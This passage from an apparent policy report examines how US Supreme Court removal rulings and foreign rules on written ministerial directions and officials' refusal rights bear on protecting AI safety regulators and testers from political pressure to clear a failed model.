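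*Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) summarizes the Supreme Court's decision. The president must give a governor notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, though written submissions may be enough. Courts can review whether the cause is sufficient, and they can order that a governor stay in office in the meantime if she meets the usual conditions for such an order. The cause must be substantial, which depends partly on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. The Court did not decide whether Trump had sufficient cause to remove Cook.

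The government had not argued that protecting the governors was unconstitutional, but Thomas raised the point in dissent, and the majority responded by pointing to earlier national banks. The first Congress created one in 1791, and its directors answered only to private stockholders. A second, also largely free of presidential control, followed in 1816. The majority saw the Federal Reserve as the successor to these banks, part of a "long tradition of independent central banking" (quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*).

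Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had voted with Roberts in *Slaughter*, dissented in *Cook*. She objected that the case did not properly raise the issue and that a few paragraphs were too little to address the "serious tension" between the two decisions. Sotomayor made a related complaint in *Slaughter*, asking why, if the founders knew that political interference could ruin monetary policy, the lesson should apply only to monetary policy. She also noted that the Federal Reserve can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million a day, which looks like executive power under the majority's own test.

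### Whether an AI regulator could claim the same exception

The Congressional Research Service suggests that the Court may look for similar examples from the founding period when it considers other officials. An AI regulator would struggle to find one. The closest example in the two opinions may be the Mint Board of 1792, which oversaw the testing of the new country's coins. Sotomayor cited the board as an early example of partial independence because one member was the chief justice, whom the president could not dismiss from the Supreme Court. Roberts answered that the president still controlled the board, since most of its members were cabinet secretaries and the president could have removed the chief justice from it.

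An AI regulator could argue instead that political interference would be harmful. If the public suspected the White House of choosing which models passed, a pass would mean little, much as suspected meddling can damage a currency. But the same argument would protect the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Sotomayor listed among the agencies likely to lose their independence. It is hard to see why the Court would accept it for AI and reject it for nuclear power.

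Congress could also try placing AI oversight inside the Federal Reserve. But AI enforcement is work that the early banks never did, and adding it might weaken the Federal Reserve's protection without securing the AI regulator's. The law firm Jones Day (2026) lists the extent of the Federal Reserve's executive power among the issues that *Cook* left unsettled.

The exception is therefore very unlikely to cover an AI enforcement body. Protected tenure has better prospects in an advisory institute that works for Congress, or possibly in a specialist court.

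### What Congress can still do

Congress can still design the agency, though it cannot choose who stays in charge. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists several options.

The Senate already has to approve the president's choice of agency heads. It can refuse a nominee who seems too close to an AI company, and the prospect of refusal may influence whom the president picks. But it cannot keep a good head in office, and it may not object to a bad nominee if the president's party controls it.

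Congress could also require Senate approval for less senior posts, such as the chief tester, but that could make the tester harder to protect from dismissal. The Congressional Research Service explains that the power to appoint normally carries the power to remove, so a president who appoints the tester with the Senate's approval could normally dismiss the tester too. If the head of the agency makes the appointment instead, older cases allow Congress some room to protect the tester.

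A supermajority rule requires more than a bare majority of votes. Suppose an AI commission has five seats, no more than three of them held by one party, and needs four votes to clear a model. The president could dismiss the two opposition members, but the president's three allies would still be one vote short. To get the fourth vote, the president would have to nominate someone from outside the party, and the Senate would have to confirm the nominee.

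This works only if the law forbids release until the commission clears a model, so that a deadlock keeps the model off the market. If companies may release a model unless the commission objects, a president who wants the release only has to dismiss enough members to prevent an objection. Under a clearance rule, however, a deadlock also holds up safe models, and the companies waiting for approval would press Congress to drop the rule.

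Congress can also set procedures, as it does for agencies generally in the Administrative Procedure Act. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned the legitimacy of such general rules. A statute could require the AI regulator to publish its test results before it decides on a release, and to give written reasons if its decision contradicts them. The president could still dismiss the head, but a replacement who approved a model that had failed its tests would have to explain why publicly.

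Finally, Congress can split an agency's powers or take them away. It could give testing to a body that reports to Congress and leave enforcement with an agency under the president. It could also write the safety threshold into the statute instead of letting the regulator set it. An order to clear a model that fails the threshold would then be unlawful.

Congress would find it difficult to take powers back, because a president is likely to veto a bill that reduces presidential control and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Gorsuch called this a ratchet, because a simple majority can hand over a power but it may take a much larger one to recover it. When Congress creates a new AI regulator, it can avoid this problem by deciding how much power to give before it gives any. The president could veto the bill creating the regulator, but then the power would not pass to the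 White House.

### Putting the president's instructions on paper

None of these options is a written-directive rule, and no court has decided whether Congress could impose one on the White House. What follows is inference from the two rulings.

Procedural rules are the most promising option. Congress could require the AI regulator to record every outside instruction about a particular company or model, including any from the White House, and to publish the record with its decision. This duty would fall on the agency, and the president could still give instructions and dismiss an agency head who ignored them, so the requirement is fairly easy to reconcile with *Slaughter*.

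A stricter rule that made the president's oral instructions invalid would be more vulnerable to constitutional challenge, because a subordinate could disregard the president's known wishes until a document arrived. The government would probably argue that the rule interferes with the supervision that Roberts thought Article II guarantees. Supporters could reply that the president keeps all his powers and need only put the instruction in writing. Requiring immediate publication would be harder to defend than requiring a written record if an instruction concerned military secrets or a live investigation.

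The other options could support such a rule but not replace it. Senators could ask a nominee to promise to disclose instructions, but they could not enforce the promise. A supermajority rule would help if it meant a member of the other party had to learn of an instruction before the commission could act on it. If one body tested a model and another cleared it, an instruction to ignore the test would be harder to hide, because the first body would have its own copy of the results.

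### The staff below the head

Most people who would test AI models are not agency heads, and *Slaughter* did not decide whether Congress can protect them. US law distinguishes ordinary employees from "inferior officers", who have some executive authority but work under a superior. A director of testing who can order a company to hand over a model might be an inferior officer, while the engineer who runs the tests is more likely to be an employee.

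In 1886 the Supreme Court held that Congress could restrict the removal of an inferior officer appointed by a department head, and in 1988 it upheld removal protection for a prosecutor who investigated senior officials. *Slaughter* did not overrule either decision. But Roberts quoted James Madison's view that a "chain of dependence" should run from the lowest officers up to the president, and Sotomayor saw nothing in that reasoning to limit it to agency heads. At the hearing, the government did not deny that its argument also applied to inferior officers and perhaps career civil servants.

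Outside lawyers see the same risk. Jones Day concludes that the decision makes such arguments possible but does not settle them. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the majority's language was extraordinarily broad and that the Court notably made no exception for civil service protections.

There are also reasons to think that the courts will leave protections for agency staff in place. Roberts wrote that the Court was not ruling on officials who were not before it. Gorsuch described the holding as one about principal officers, meaning those at the top. And in 2010 the Court objected to an arrangement in which protected officials supervised other protected officials, which put two layers of protection between the president and the lower group. Now that the president can dismiss the heads at will, protecting the staff creates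 only one layer.

Ordinary civil servants keep their statutory protection for now. To dismiss one for misconduct or poor work, an agency must generally give reasons and advance notice and let the employee reply. The employee can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, but that appeal may now offer less protection than it did. In 2025 the Supreme Court allowed Trump to keep a dismissed board member, Cathy Harris, out of office while she challenged her removal. Sotomayor expects the board to come under presidential control. If it does, a tester who appealed against a politically motivated dismissal would be appealing to people the president could also dismiss.

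The president can also take posts out of the protected group. The civil service statute excludes jobs "of a confidential policy-determining, policy-making or policy-advocating character". In February 2026 the government issued a rule that uses this exclusion to create a category called Schedule Policy/Career, whose employees remain career staff but lose the usual protection against dismissal. According to Gorsuch, the change covers "tens of thousands" of additional posts in executive and independent agencies. *Slaughter* did not decide whether the rule is lawful.

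Whether a job counts as making policy depends largely on how the government describes it. Running a fixed set of tests on a model does not sound like making policy, but setting the pass mark does, and advising the head on whether to approve a release might too. In a small AI office the same few specialists may do all three, so the people whose judgement matters most could be the easiest to reclassify.

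Specialists in their first government jobs have even less protection. Many new employees must wait one or two years before the statute's main protections apply, and some temporary appointments are excluded entirely. The type and length of an appointment can reduce a person's protection, though fast hiring alone does not. An engineer who joins for two years may leave before gaining any security, and even one who gains it can lose the job if the agency declines to renew the appointment at the end of the term. Governments often recruit AI experts on short-term appointments because they need them quickly, which leaves those experts more exposed to pressure from someone who wants a model cleared by Friday.

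### State regulators

Article II concerns the president and does not bind state governments, so a state's own constitution determines whether the state can protect the head of an AI regulator from the governor. In *Slaughter*, Roberts explained that most of the early states had weak governors who could act only with a council's consent, and that the framers of the national Constitution deliberately chose another model. Many states still divide executive power, for example by electing the attorney general separately from the governor.

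A state legislature could therefore give an AI regulator a fixed term and narrow grounds for removal, if the state constitution allows it. If the constitution is unclear, a governor who wanted to dismiss the regulator could ask the state's courts to adopt Roberts's reasoning, but the courts would not have to do so. According to Sotomayor, some early state constitutions gave the governor executive power in words similar to Article II's and still allowed limits on dismissal.

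The safest course would be to put the protection in the state constitution, because a later legislature could repeal a statute. A constitutional amendment is harder to pass but also harder to undo. Even then, Congress can override state laws on AI, so a regulator who cannot be dismissed may still have little to enforce.

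## Rules on how a government may instruct a regulator

Protected tenure limits what a government can do to an official who ignores an instruction. Other rules determine what form an instruction must take, who gets to see it, and whether the government may give it at all. These rules can help the head of the regulator and also its staff, including the specialist who tested the failed AI model.

The table lists five such rules, roughly from the least strict to the most.

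| Rule | Example | Can a minister give an order about one company? |
|---|---|---|
| A superior must confirm an oral order in writing | India's senior civil services | Yes |
| An official who objects can require a written order, which makes the minister responsible | UK ministerial directions on spending | Yes |
| A minister must publish directions and may not direct the outcome of a single case | Australia's markets regulator, New Zealand's Crown entities | Only, in Australia, to start an investigation |
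| A minister may give general instructions only | French prosecutors since 2013 | No |
| Nobody may give instructions | EU data protection authorities | No |

### Confirming an oral order

The 1968 conduct rules for India's All India Services cover senior administrators and police officers, among others. Under rule 3(3), officials use their own best judgement unless a superior directs them otherwise. The superior must "ordinarily" give the direction in writing. If an oral order is unavoidable, the superior must confirm it in writing immediately, and the official must ask for that confirmation as soon as possible.

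The official's duty to ask for written confirmation is the more useful half of the rule, because a superior who wants to leave no trace will not volunteer it. If the official asks in writing, the request is itself a record that somebody gave an order.

The Department of Personnel & Training's *The All India Services (Conduct) Rules, 1968* (1989) reproduces passages from a separate office manual on messages from a minister's staff. An aide who passes on a minister's oral order must confirm it in writing. If the order breaks the rules, the official who receives it must point this out and ask the head of the department for clear orders. The document also includes a 1988 memorandum that extends these duties to secret matters and records that officials had not always followed them.

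A group of retired civil servants asked India's Supreme Court to require every civil servant to record all instructions and suggestions, including those from legislators and business interests. The government's lawyer answered that the conduct rules already dealt with recording. In *T.S.R. Subramanian & Ors. Versus Union of India & Ors* (2013), Justice K.S. Radhakrishnan wrote that civil servants cannot function on oral orders, suggestions or proposals, and should record any that they act on. He explained that officials who leave no record take a risk, because they cannot later claim that the decision was someone else's. Unrecorded orders also defeat the public's right to information, because they leave no document to disclose.

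The court's order was narrower than its reasoning. It told the states to issue directions like rule 3(3) within three months, but that rule covers only orders from an official superior, so it does not require officials to record what a company's lobbyist tells them. Radhakrishnan quoted a 1962 proposal by a committee on corruption that officials who dealt with company representatives keep a diary of every interview, at the office or at home. Their superiors would treat any unrecorded business as irregular conduct.

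Suppose India's rules apply to the hypothetical call about the failed AI model, with its Friday deadline. On Wednesday, the official emails the caller to ask for written confirmation and tells the head of the body that the order conflicts with the statute. The caller must then confirm the order or drop it. But neither the rule nor the manual states that an unconfirmed order lapses. If the caller hasn't replied by Friday and the official clears the model anyway, the record will show the decision as the official's own. The rule therefore works only if the official is brave enough to ask for confirmation.

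### Making the minister responsible

In the UK, some senior officials can insist on a written order before they carry out a minister's spending decision. Each government department has an accounting officer, usually its most senior civil servant, who answers to parliament for its spending. According to the Institute for Government, a British think tank, accounting officers apply four tests. The first two, regularity and propriety, concern whether the spending stays within what parliament has authorised. The other two, value for money and feasibility, concern whether it will achieve anything. An accounting officer who thinks a decision fails any of the tests must ask the minister for a written direction. If the minister gives one, the official carries out the decision and the minister is responsible for it.

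The government's collection *Ministerial Directions* states that there has been a presumption in favour of publishing these documents since 2011. According to the government's guidance *Public spending*, the head of the national audit body also receives a copy and informs parliament's Public Accounts Committee.

The Institute for Government counted 55 directions between 1990 and February 2015, or about two a year. In 2020 there were 19, the highest number ever, compared with an average of fewer than three a year over the previous decade (Institute for Government, 2021). That was the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, when departments had to set up large schemes quickly and could hardly have had good evidence of value for money, so a high count need not mean that ministers behaved badly.

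A low number of directions is just as hard to interpret. Prospect's *No minister* points out that ministers and officials settle many disagreements informally before anyone asks for a direction, and that nobody knows how many directions officials have avoided by persuading the minister. Nobody knows how often the official gave way, either. Prospect adds that asking for a direction may harm a permanent secretary's career, whereas ministers rarely seem to suffer even when the direction proves to be a mistake. In terms of the incentive model, the chance of exposure is high but the penalty is small, so publication may not deter a minister much.

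The UK procedure would not help the official who takes the call about the AI model, because it exists for spending decisions and clearing a model costs the government almost nothing. The procedure is also for the most senior officials. A Treasury answer on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records, counted 41 published directions since April 2011, of which permanent secretaries or their stand-ins had requested 38.

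A country could extend the procedure to safety decisions. The tester would report the call to the regulator's chief executive, who would tell the minister in writing that the model had failed and ask for a direction. The minister would have to sign the direction or back down by Friday. If she signed, the auditors would receive a copy, but the chief executive would then clear the model.

### What writing changes

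A written order shows who gave it. Someone who phones a regulator with an instruction may be speaking for the minister, guessing what she wants, or doing a favour for the company. When the official asks for a signature, the minister's office has to find out whether the minister will take responsibility for the order, and some orders will be dropped.

Whoever writes the instruction then has to think of a reason, because an order to "clear this model" looks odd on paper without one. India's rule 3(3) requires the order in writing but not the reason, so a legislature that wants reasons should require them expressly. Ministers can give false reasons, but a written reason stays the same, and investigators can later compare it with the test results and the minister's diary.

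The document is also evidence for parliament and the courts. In 1991, Tim Lankester, the senior official in Britain's overseas aid department, objected that a dam at Pergau in Malaysia was a bad use of £234 million of aid. The foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, directed him in writing to go ahead. The national auditors reported on the project in 1993, a parliamentary committee took up their report, and a campaign group went to court. In 1994 the High Court ruled that the aid was unlawful because the project was so economically unsound. Lankester had objected only to the waste of money, but his objection helped to expose a breach of the law. The ruling came three years after he objected, and a delay that long could be too late to prevent harm if the decision were to release a dangerous product.

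A written instruction also shifts blame from the official to whoever gave it. Peter Riddell, then head of the Institute for Government, told Civil Service World that permanent secretaries seek a direction to protect themselves when they appear before a parliamentary committee. The Indian court said that officials with no written order have to defend the decision as their own. Neither system guarantees that a signed order will protect an official who knowingly breaks the criminal law.

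### Public directions about general matters

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) regulates companies and financial markets. Under section 12 of the *Australian Securities and Investments Commission Act 2001* (2025), the responsible minister can direct it on the policies and priorities it should follow. The minister must first notify ASIC in writing and give its chair an adequate opportunity to discuss the need for the direction. ASIC must comply with a direction, but the minister may not give one under this section about a particular case.

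The direction has to take the form of a legislative instrument, a type of legal document that ministers make under powers from parliament. A telephone call therefore creates no duty for ASIC under section 12, whereas in India an unconfirmed oral order is still an order, though an improper one. A separate Australian law requires the government to enter legislative instruments in a public register and lay them before parliament.

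The ban on directing single cases has an exception. Section 14 of the same Act lets the minister direct ASIC in writing to investigate a particular matter if she thinks this is in the public interest. She can make ASIC open a case but cannot tell it what to conclude. This power is sensible if a regulator has grown too close to an industry and is ignoring complaints. A minister could also misuse it to trouble a company she dislikes, since an investigation is costly even for a firm that has done nothing wrong.

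A formal direction gives the public a specific document to request. ASIC's *Request under the Freedom of Information Act 1982 for access to documents* (2016) replies to a man who wrote that the minister had directed ASIC to review an insurer, CommInsure, after media coverage of how it handled claims. His request does not prove that she gave such a direction. Ministers can also press a regulator to investigate by making a speech instead of issuing a formal direction.

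New Zealand's Crown Entities Act 2004 sorts public bodies by how independent they are of ministers. Some must give effect to government policy when a minister directs them to, and others need only have regard to it. Ministers cannot give policy directions to "independent Crown entities", such as the competition authority, unless another law allows it. A minister who gives a direction must consult the body first, then publish the direction in the official gazette and present it to parliament.

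The Act also states that it does not authorise a minister to require a particular act or result in respect of a particular person. If a minister's general rule happens to cover only one company's model, the regulator can cite the reference to results and argue that the minister is requiring a particular result for that company.

Under rules like these, the caller has no power to order the official to clear the model. The minister could instead direct the regulator to decide all applications within a week, but she would have to do so publicly, and the regulator could still reject any of them. A week may be too short to test a model properly, so even a general direction can affect the result.

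### Banning instructions in single cases

French prosecutors, unlike independent regulators, belong to a hierarchy headed by the justice minister. This makes them a good test of whether a government can give up control of individual cases while keeping control of policy.

Before 2013, France's justice minister could order a prosecutor to bring a case, but had to put the order in writing and add it to the case file. France decided that this rule was not enough, and a law of July 2013 removed the power. The minister may still issue general instructions, such as to prioritise a type of crime, and must publish a yearly report on them, but may not give instructions in individual cases. In 2000, the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organisation, had recommended that countries which allow instructions in individual cases adopt safeguards, including a requirement that the instructions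 be in writing.

The ban changed less than it may appear, because the old power allowed the minister to order a prosecution but not to stop one. An order to drop a case already had no clear basis in that provision. The ban simplifies matters for prosecutors, who no longer have to check whether an instruction has the right form, because no form would make it valid.

However, the minister still had considerable influence over prosecutors' careers, and prosecutors kept sending the ministry reports about sensitive cases. A minister can misuse such information without giving any instructions. In 2019 a special court convicted a former justice minister, Jean-Jacques Urvoas, of passing confidential information about a criminal investigation to the member of parliament it concerned.

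Under a French-style rule, the call about the AI model is improper even if the minister is willing to sign the instruction. The official can answer that the law forbids instructions about a single model. But if the ministry can ask for daily progress reports on that model and also decides on the official's next promotion, it may be able to pressure the official without giving an instruction.

### Banning all instructions

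The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has one of the strictest rules. Article 52 requires the members of each national data protection authority to remain free from external influence, direct or indirect. They may "neither seek nor take instructions from anybody". The ban on seeking instructions stops an official from asking the ministry which decision it would welcome.

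The rule developed from the requirement of "complete independence" that the EU's Court of Justice enforced in *Commission v Germany*. The state governments in that case could cancel or replace the authorities' decisions, and Germany said this scrutiny only made sure the authorities obeyed the law. Advocate General Ján Mazák, an adviser to the court, recommended ruling for Germany because the European Commission had not shown that the scrutiny made the authorities less independent, but the judges did not require such proof.

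They gave practical reasons for taking the mere risk of political influence seriously. A state government might take part in the data processing, for instance through a partnership with a private company, or it might want access to a company's database for tax collection or policing. In either case it would have reasons to prefer weak enforcement. A government that buys AI systems or wants to use them for security is in a similar position when its regulator tests them.

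*Commission v Austria* (2012) dealt with pressure that involves no instructions. Austrian law already provided that members of the data protection commission were independent and took no instructions. The Court of Justice called this necessary but not sufficient, and objected to three features of the commission:

- The member who managed its daily business was a federal official with a superior, who could assess that member's work and affect promotion.
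- Its office was part of the Federal Chancellery, the head of government's department, and the chancellery's own officials staffed it.
- The chancellor had an unconditional right to be informed about every aspect of its work.

The court feared that an official whose superior could help or harm their career would try to please that superior. It also thought the right to information was too broad, because it could expose the commission to indirect influence. Similar weaknesses remained in France after the ban on instructions. The judges accepted that the commission did not need a separate budget, but the GDPR now requires one. It also requires each authority to choose its own staff, who answer only to its members.

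This degree of separation is unusual even in the EU. Competition authorities must still follow general policy rules from their governments, and the EU's AI Act requires national authorities to act independently but does not repeat the ban on seeking or taking instructions.

If the GDPR's rule protected the official in the hypothetical case, no minister could order them to clear the model, in writing or otherwise. The official would work for the regulator, not the ministry, and the ministry would have no general right to see the file. A government that thought the regulator had made a mistake could ask parliament to change the threshold, and the company could go to court. Both routes would be slow for a government with an urgent and honest concern, which is the main drawback of such a strict rule.

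### Pressure that the rules miss

The caller may only hint, for example by saying that the minister "would be sorry to see this model delayed". The Indian judgment mentions suggestions, but the rule it extended covers directions, and a caller asked to confirm a direction can reply that she never gave one. The official can still put that reply on file and decide as if the call had not happened. The GDPR's ban on indirect influence does cover hints, but somebody would have to prove that the remark was one.

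A better rule would require officials to record every outside contact about a pending decision, whoever made it and whatever they called it. Officials would not have to judge whether a remark amounted to an instruction, and the same rule would cover the company's representatives and the minister's. Recording would also become routine, so a log entry would not look like an accusation. People could still meet where nobody takes notes, but an official who left such a meeting out of the log would be breaking a clear rule.

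An adviser with no formal authority can still put pressure on a regulator. Under Australia's Act, only the minister can give ASIC a direction, so an adviser's call has no legal effect. But the official who takes the call cannot know whether the adviser speaks for the minister, and may not want to find out by refusing. If the call becomes a scandal, the minister can say she knew nothing about it. India's manual deals with this best, because it treats the aide as a messenger and requires the aide to put the message in writing. It would be stronger still if the minister had to sign the message.

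Governments can also influence cases through general policy. In May 2025, the British government published a "strategic steer" that asked the Competition and Markets Authority to support economic growth and investment. It did not tell the authority how to decide any case, and most of the rules above would allow it. But ministers had pushed out the authority's chair four months earlier, and staff could infer that ministers would want them to approve a merger that a large investor wanted. The steer was at least public, so companies and consumer groups could argue about what it meant. A legislature could also require the regulator to explain in each decision how far it had relied on such a steer, and no steer should be able to lower a threshold set by statute.

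National security is a harder problem because publication may do real damage. A report on how an AI model failed its test might help someone misuse the model. In the UK, an accounting officer who receives a confidential direction must share it with the chairs of the Public Accounts Committee and of the committee that oversees the department. A Treasury answer on Parallel Parliament adds that the official must explain why the matter is confidential and when it is likely to be publishable. The public does not learn even that the direction exists. In *Ministerial Powers*, the Treasury minister James Murray (2026) was asked whether the government had issued any confidential directions since July 2024, and he replied that it does not publish information about them.

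Secrecy can justify delaying publication of an order, but the order should still be in writing. India's Department of Personnel & Training tells officials to record sensitive orders in the normal way and then classify and store the papers securely. A government could also publish the number of secret directions it gives each year. This would reveal very little about any of them, but it would show whether ministers had begun to use secrecy routinely.

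None of these rules covers an official who does what the government wants before anyone asks. In the Austrian case, the Court of Justice addressed this by removing officials' reasons to please the government, such as a ministry's control over promotions. Good records can also help a little. If an official must explain in writing why a model that failed is going on the market, and has no order to attach, the official has to justify the decision on its merits.

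### The danger of a proper form

One objection to written directives is that they make improper pressure look respectable. A minister who would be embarrassed to be caught pressuring a regulator by phone can instead sign a letter about growth and innovation, follow the procedure and claim to have been open. The letter also gives the official an excuse for obeying, and in the incentive model an excuse was enough to make even an official with protected tenure give in. The UK's experience gives the objection some support, since ministers there were willing to sign 19 directions in one year.

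Whether the objection succeeds depends on what would happen without the rule. If ministers already give orders by telephone, requiring them to write the orders down adds a record without creating a new power. But if the law forbids orders about single cases, a procedure for giving them in writing makes things worse by permitting them. A written-directive rule therefore suits a testing body inside a ministry, where the minister is already in charge. For a regulator that the law protects from instructions, it would be better to keep the ban and require officials to record any attempt to break it.

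Where ministers can direct a regulator, procedural details can make that power harder to abuse. The official's objection should be published with the minister's order, so that readers can see what the minister knew when she signed it. The order could take effect only some days after publication, which would give parliament or a court time to act before the model is released. A minister facing a real emergency could ask for a shorter delay, but would have to say what the emergency was.

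It is sometimes fair for a written order to excuse the official who follows it. According to Civil Service World, the UK system is based on the idea that only a minister has the democratic mandate to take risks with public money. An elected politician can reasonably fund a hospital programme that may be poor value, and it would be unjust to blame the official who warned her. Arguably, ministers should also be able to accept some risk from an AI model for its benefits, if the statute leaves them that choice.

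The result of a safety test is a finding of fact. A minister can take responsibility for releasing a model that failed, but she cannot change the result. The result and the release decision should therefore be in separate documents, with the tester signing the first and the minister signing the second. If the minister's office asks the tester to change the result, putting the order in writing does not solve the problem, so the tester needs a right to refuse.

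## The official's right to refuse

A tester can refuse when a minister's office asks for a different result on a failed safety test, but may lose their job for it. Whether the law protects the tester depends on the country and the reason for refusing. Germany, France, Austria and the United States all give some protection to officials who refuse to break the law, though the conditions differ widely. Officials who refuse a lawful order because they think it is seriously wrong have far less protection.

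### Six ways to object

Timothy Rainey, a programme director at the US State Department, refused an order on the ground that it was illegal. A supervisor had told him to make a contractor rehire a subcontractor it had fired. Government Executive (2016) reported that the order conflicted with the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rules. After Rainey refused, his supervisors gave him a poor performance review and took away his contracting duties.

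Lillian Ladele registered births, deaths and marriages for the London borough of Islington. When civil partnerships for same-sex couples began in 2005, she refused to conduct them as a matter of Christian conscience. She swapped shifts with colleagues until some of them complained, and the council then disciplined her. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights ruled by five votes to two that the UK had not violated her rights.

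An official who records a dissent still lets the decision go ahead. Tim Lankester recorded his objection to aid for the Pergau dam, and the record later helped a court find the aid unlawful.

Reassignment passes the task to someone else. North Carolina introduced it for magistrates in 2015, with a law that let them opt out of performing marriages if they had a sincere religious objection. Those who opted out had to stop performing all marriages, not only those of same-sex couples, for at least six months. In McDowell County every magistrate opted out, and the state had to bring in magistrates from a neighbouring county.

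An official who resigns avoids the task but leaves the post to someone who may be more willing to do it. In February 2025, the US Justice Department ordered prosecutors in Manhattan to drop corruption charges against New York's mayor, Eric Adams. Danielle Sassoon, the acting head of their office, objected in a letter to the attorney general and resigned.

A whistleblower takes the matter outside the chain of command. David Graham, a drug-safety scientist at the US Food and Drug Administration, told a Senate committee in November 2004 that his managers had pressed him to soften his conclusions about the painkiller Vioxx. The agency disputed his account. His position resembled the AI tester's because the argument was about what the evidence showed as well as what to do next.

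Officials can combine these responses. Sassoon refused before she resigned, and a tester could record a dissent, ask for reassignment and report the call to an outside body on the same day.

### Replacing a prosecutor who objects

Paragraph 10 of the Council of Europe's *The Role of Public Prosecution in the Criminal Justice System* (2000), a recommendation that does not bind governments, lets any prosecutor ask for an instruction in writing. Under the same paragraph, a prosecutor who believes that an instruction is illegal or goes against their conscience should have access to an internal procedure that may lead to their replacement.

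The explanatory memorandum describes this as a way between two extremes. It argues that giving every prosecutor a general right to refuse on grounds of conscience would lead to excesses that appeals could not deal with properly, and would draw the courts into everyday relations between prosecutors and their superiors. But it also argues that forcing prosecutors to carry out orders they think unlawful or wrong would be unacceptable in human terms and potentially dangerous for civil liberties.

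Putting the instruction in writing makes the superior directly responsible for it. Not every instruction has to be in writing, because superiors give many routine ones. The stated purpose of replacement, which the prosecutor must request, is to let someone else carry out the disputed instruction. Prosecutors who use the procedure when circumstances warrant it must not suffer in their careers. The memorandum does not specify who decides whether the circumstances warranted it, so a superior could punish an objector by claiming that they did not.

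The recommendation also includes safeguards other than replacement. Under paragraph 13, governments should in principle be unable to order prosecutors to drop a particular case. Where a government can order a prosecution, prosecutors should remain free to put their own legal arguments to the court, even if their written submissions must reflect the instruction. A prosecutor who disagrees with the instruction can therefore be heard outside the hierarchy before the court decides.

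### Objecting twice in Germany

German civil servants must obey their superiors but are personally responsible for the legality of what they do. Remonstration, a duty to object before carrying out a doubtful order, deals with the conflict between these two rules. Section 63 of the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Bundesbeamtengesetz* (2024), the federal civil service statute, sets out the steps:

1. An official who doubts that an order is lawful must raise this with the immediate superior without delay.
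2. If the superior upholds the order and the official still has doubts, the official must go to the next superior up.
3. If that person confirms the order, the official must carry it out but is no longer responsible for its legality.
4. The official can demand the confirmation in writing.

The official still has no duty to obey if the act would violate human dignity, or if the official can recognise it as a criminal or regulatory offence. If danger is imminent and the higher superior cannot decide in time, the official must act at once and can ask for written confirmation immediately afterwards.

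Section 36 of the Beamtenstatusgesetz, the statute for state and local officials, contains the same steps in the text that the Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz publishes. People may understand their sequence differently in practice. Bezirksregierung Münster's *Remonstration*, a staff council's leaflet for teachers, advises that a teacher must carry out the order once the head teacher upholds it, and may then take remaining doubts higher. The statute instead requires officials to obey after the higher superior confirms the order, and the emergency rule would be largely pointless if they had to obey while they waited.

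The German procedure distinguishes between unlawful orders and criminal ones. Suppose the law forbids the regulator to clear an AI model that fails its safety test, but does not make clearing one an offence. A German official ordered to clear such a model would have to object twice and then sign. The official's superiors would have to take responsibility, but the model would still reach the market. Both statutes apply only to civil servants with official status, so they would not cover an engineer on an ordinary employment contract.

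### A duty to disobey in France

Article L121-10 of France's civil service code requires officials to follow a superior's instructions unless the order is manifestly illegal and likely to seriously compromise a public interest. In that case, they have a duty to disobey. La Grande Conversation's *État de droit* (2024) traces the rule to *Langneur*, a decision by France's highest administrative court in November 1944. An official had helped people draw unemployment benefit they were not entitled to, and the court did not accept the mayor's orders as an excuse.

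The date of *Langneur* matters because French lawyers had earlier argued for strict obedience. *L'obéissance du fonctionnaire* (2026), published by Institut FSU, a trade union's research institute, quotes the interwar jurist Georges Renard, who held that officials must obey even orders they judge to be illegal. In 1941 the Vichy regime gave France its first general civil service statute, which based discipline on the authority of superiors and the obedience of subordinates.

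Both conditions in the present rule are hard to meet. The French government guide *L'essentiel de la jurisprudence du droit de la fonction publique* (fonction-publique.gouv.fr, 2020) explains that the rule applies only in the gravest situations, which often involve crimes. Its examples of orders that did not qualify include a demand that an official return to work after a dispute over annual leave and the posting of a school librarian to a particular school. An official who obeys an order that meets both conditions can be prosecuted, because French criminal law does not excuse a manifestly illegal act just because a lawful authority ordered it.

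*Obéir, désobéir* (2024), a leaflet by the union Solidaires FP, reproduces the neighbouring Article L121-9, under which superiors keep their own responsibility even when their subordinates are also responsible.

Under the French test, an official might well be entitled to refuse an order to clear an AI model that had plainly failed a statutory safety threshold. The official probably could not refuse an order to use a weaker safety test whose legality experts dispute, because that order would not be manifestly illegal.

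### When an Austrian order lapses

Article 20(1) of Austria's constitution lets an official refuse an instruction if the person giving it has no authority to do so or if obeying it would break the criminal law. The first ground would help with the Friday telephone call. If the caller is an adviser with no authority over the official, the official could refuse without deciding whether the model should be on the market.

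If an order seems unlawful in some other way, section 44 of the civil service statute requires the official to tell the superior about the doubts before obeying, unless the matter is too urgent to wait. The superior must then put the order in writing, or the law treats it as withdrawn. India's rule on oral orders does not treat an order as withdrawn if the superior fails to put it in writing.

Austrian officials also have a duty to report. A 1995 court ruling, summarised by the legal database JUSLINE, held that an official who learns of unlawful conduct within their own area of work has both the right and the duty to tell the head of the office. The official's concerns need not prove correct.

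Austria can also free some officials from instructions entirely. Their superiors must still keep a right to information about their work and, with some exceptions, a right to remove them, according to the Constitute Project's *Austria 2013* (2013), an English text of the constitution. Those powers considerably limit the officials' freedom. The EU's Court of Justice objected to a similar right to information when it ruled on Austria's data protection commission.

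### Rainey and the Follow the Rules Act

A US federal employee who is punished for refusing an illegal order can complain to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates such cases, and then to the Merit Systems Protection Board. This protection comes after the punishment, and it does not stop the employer from giving the task to somebody else.

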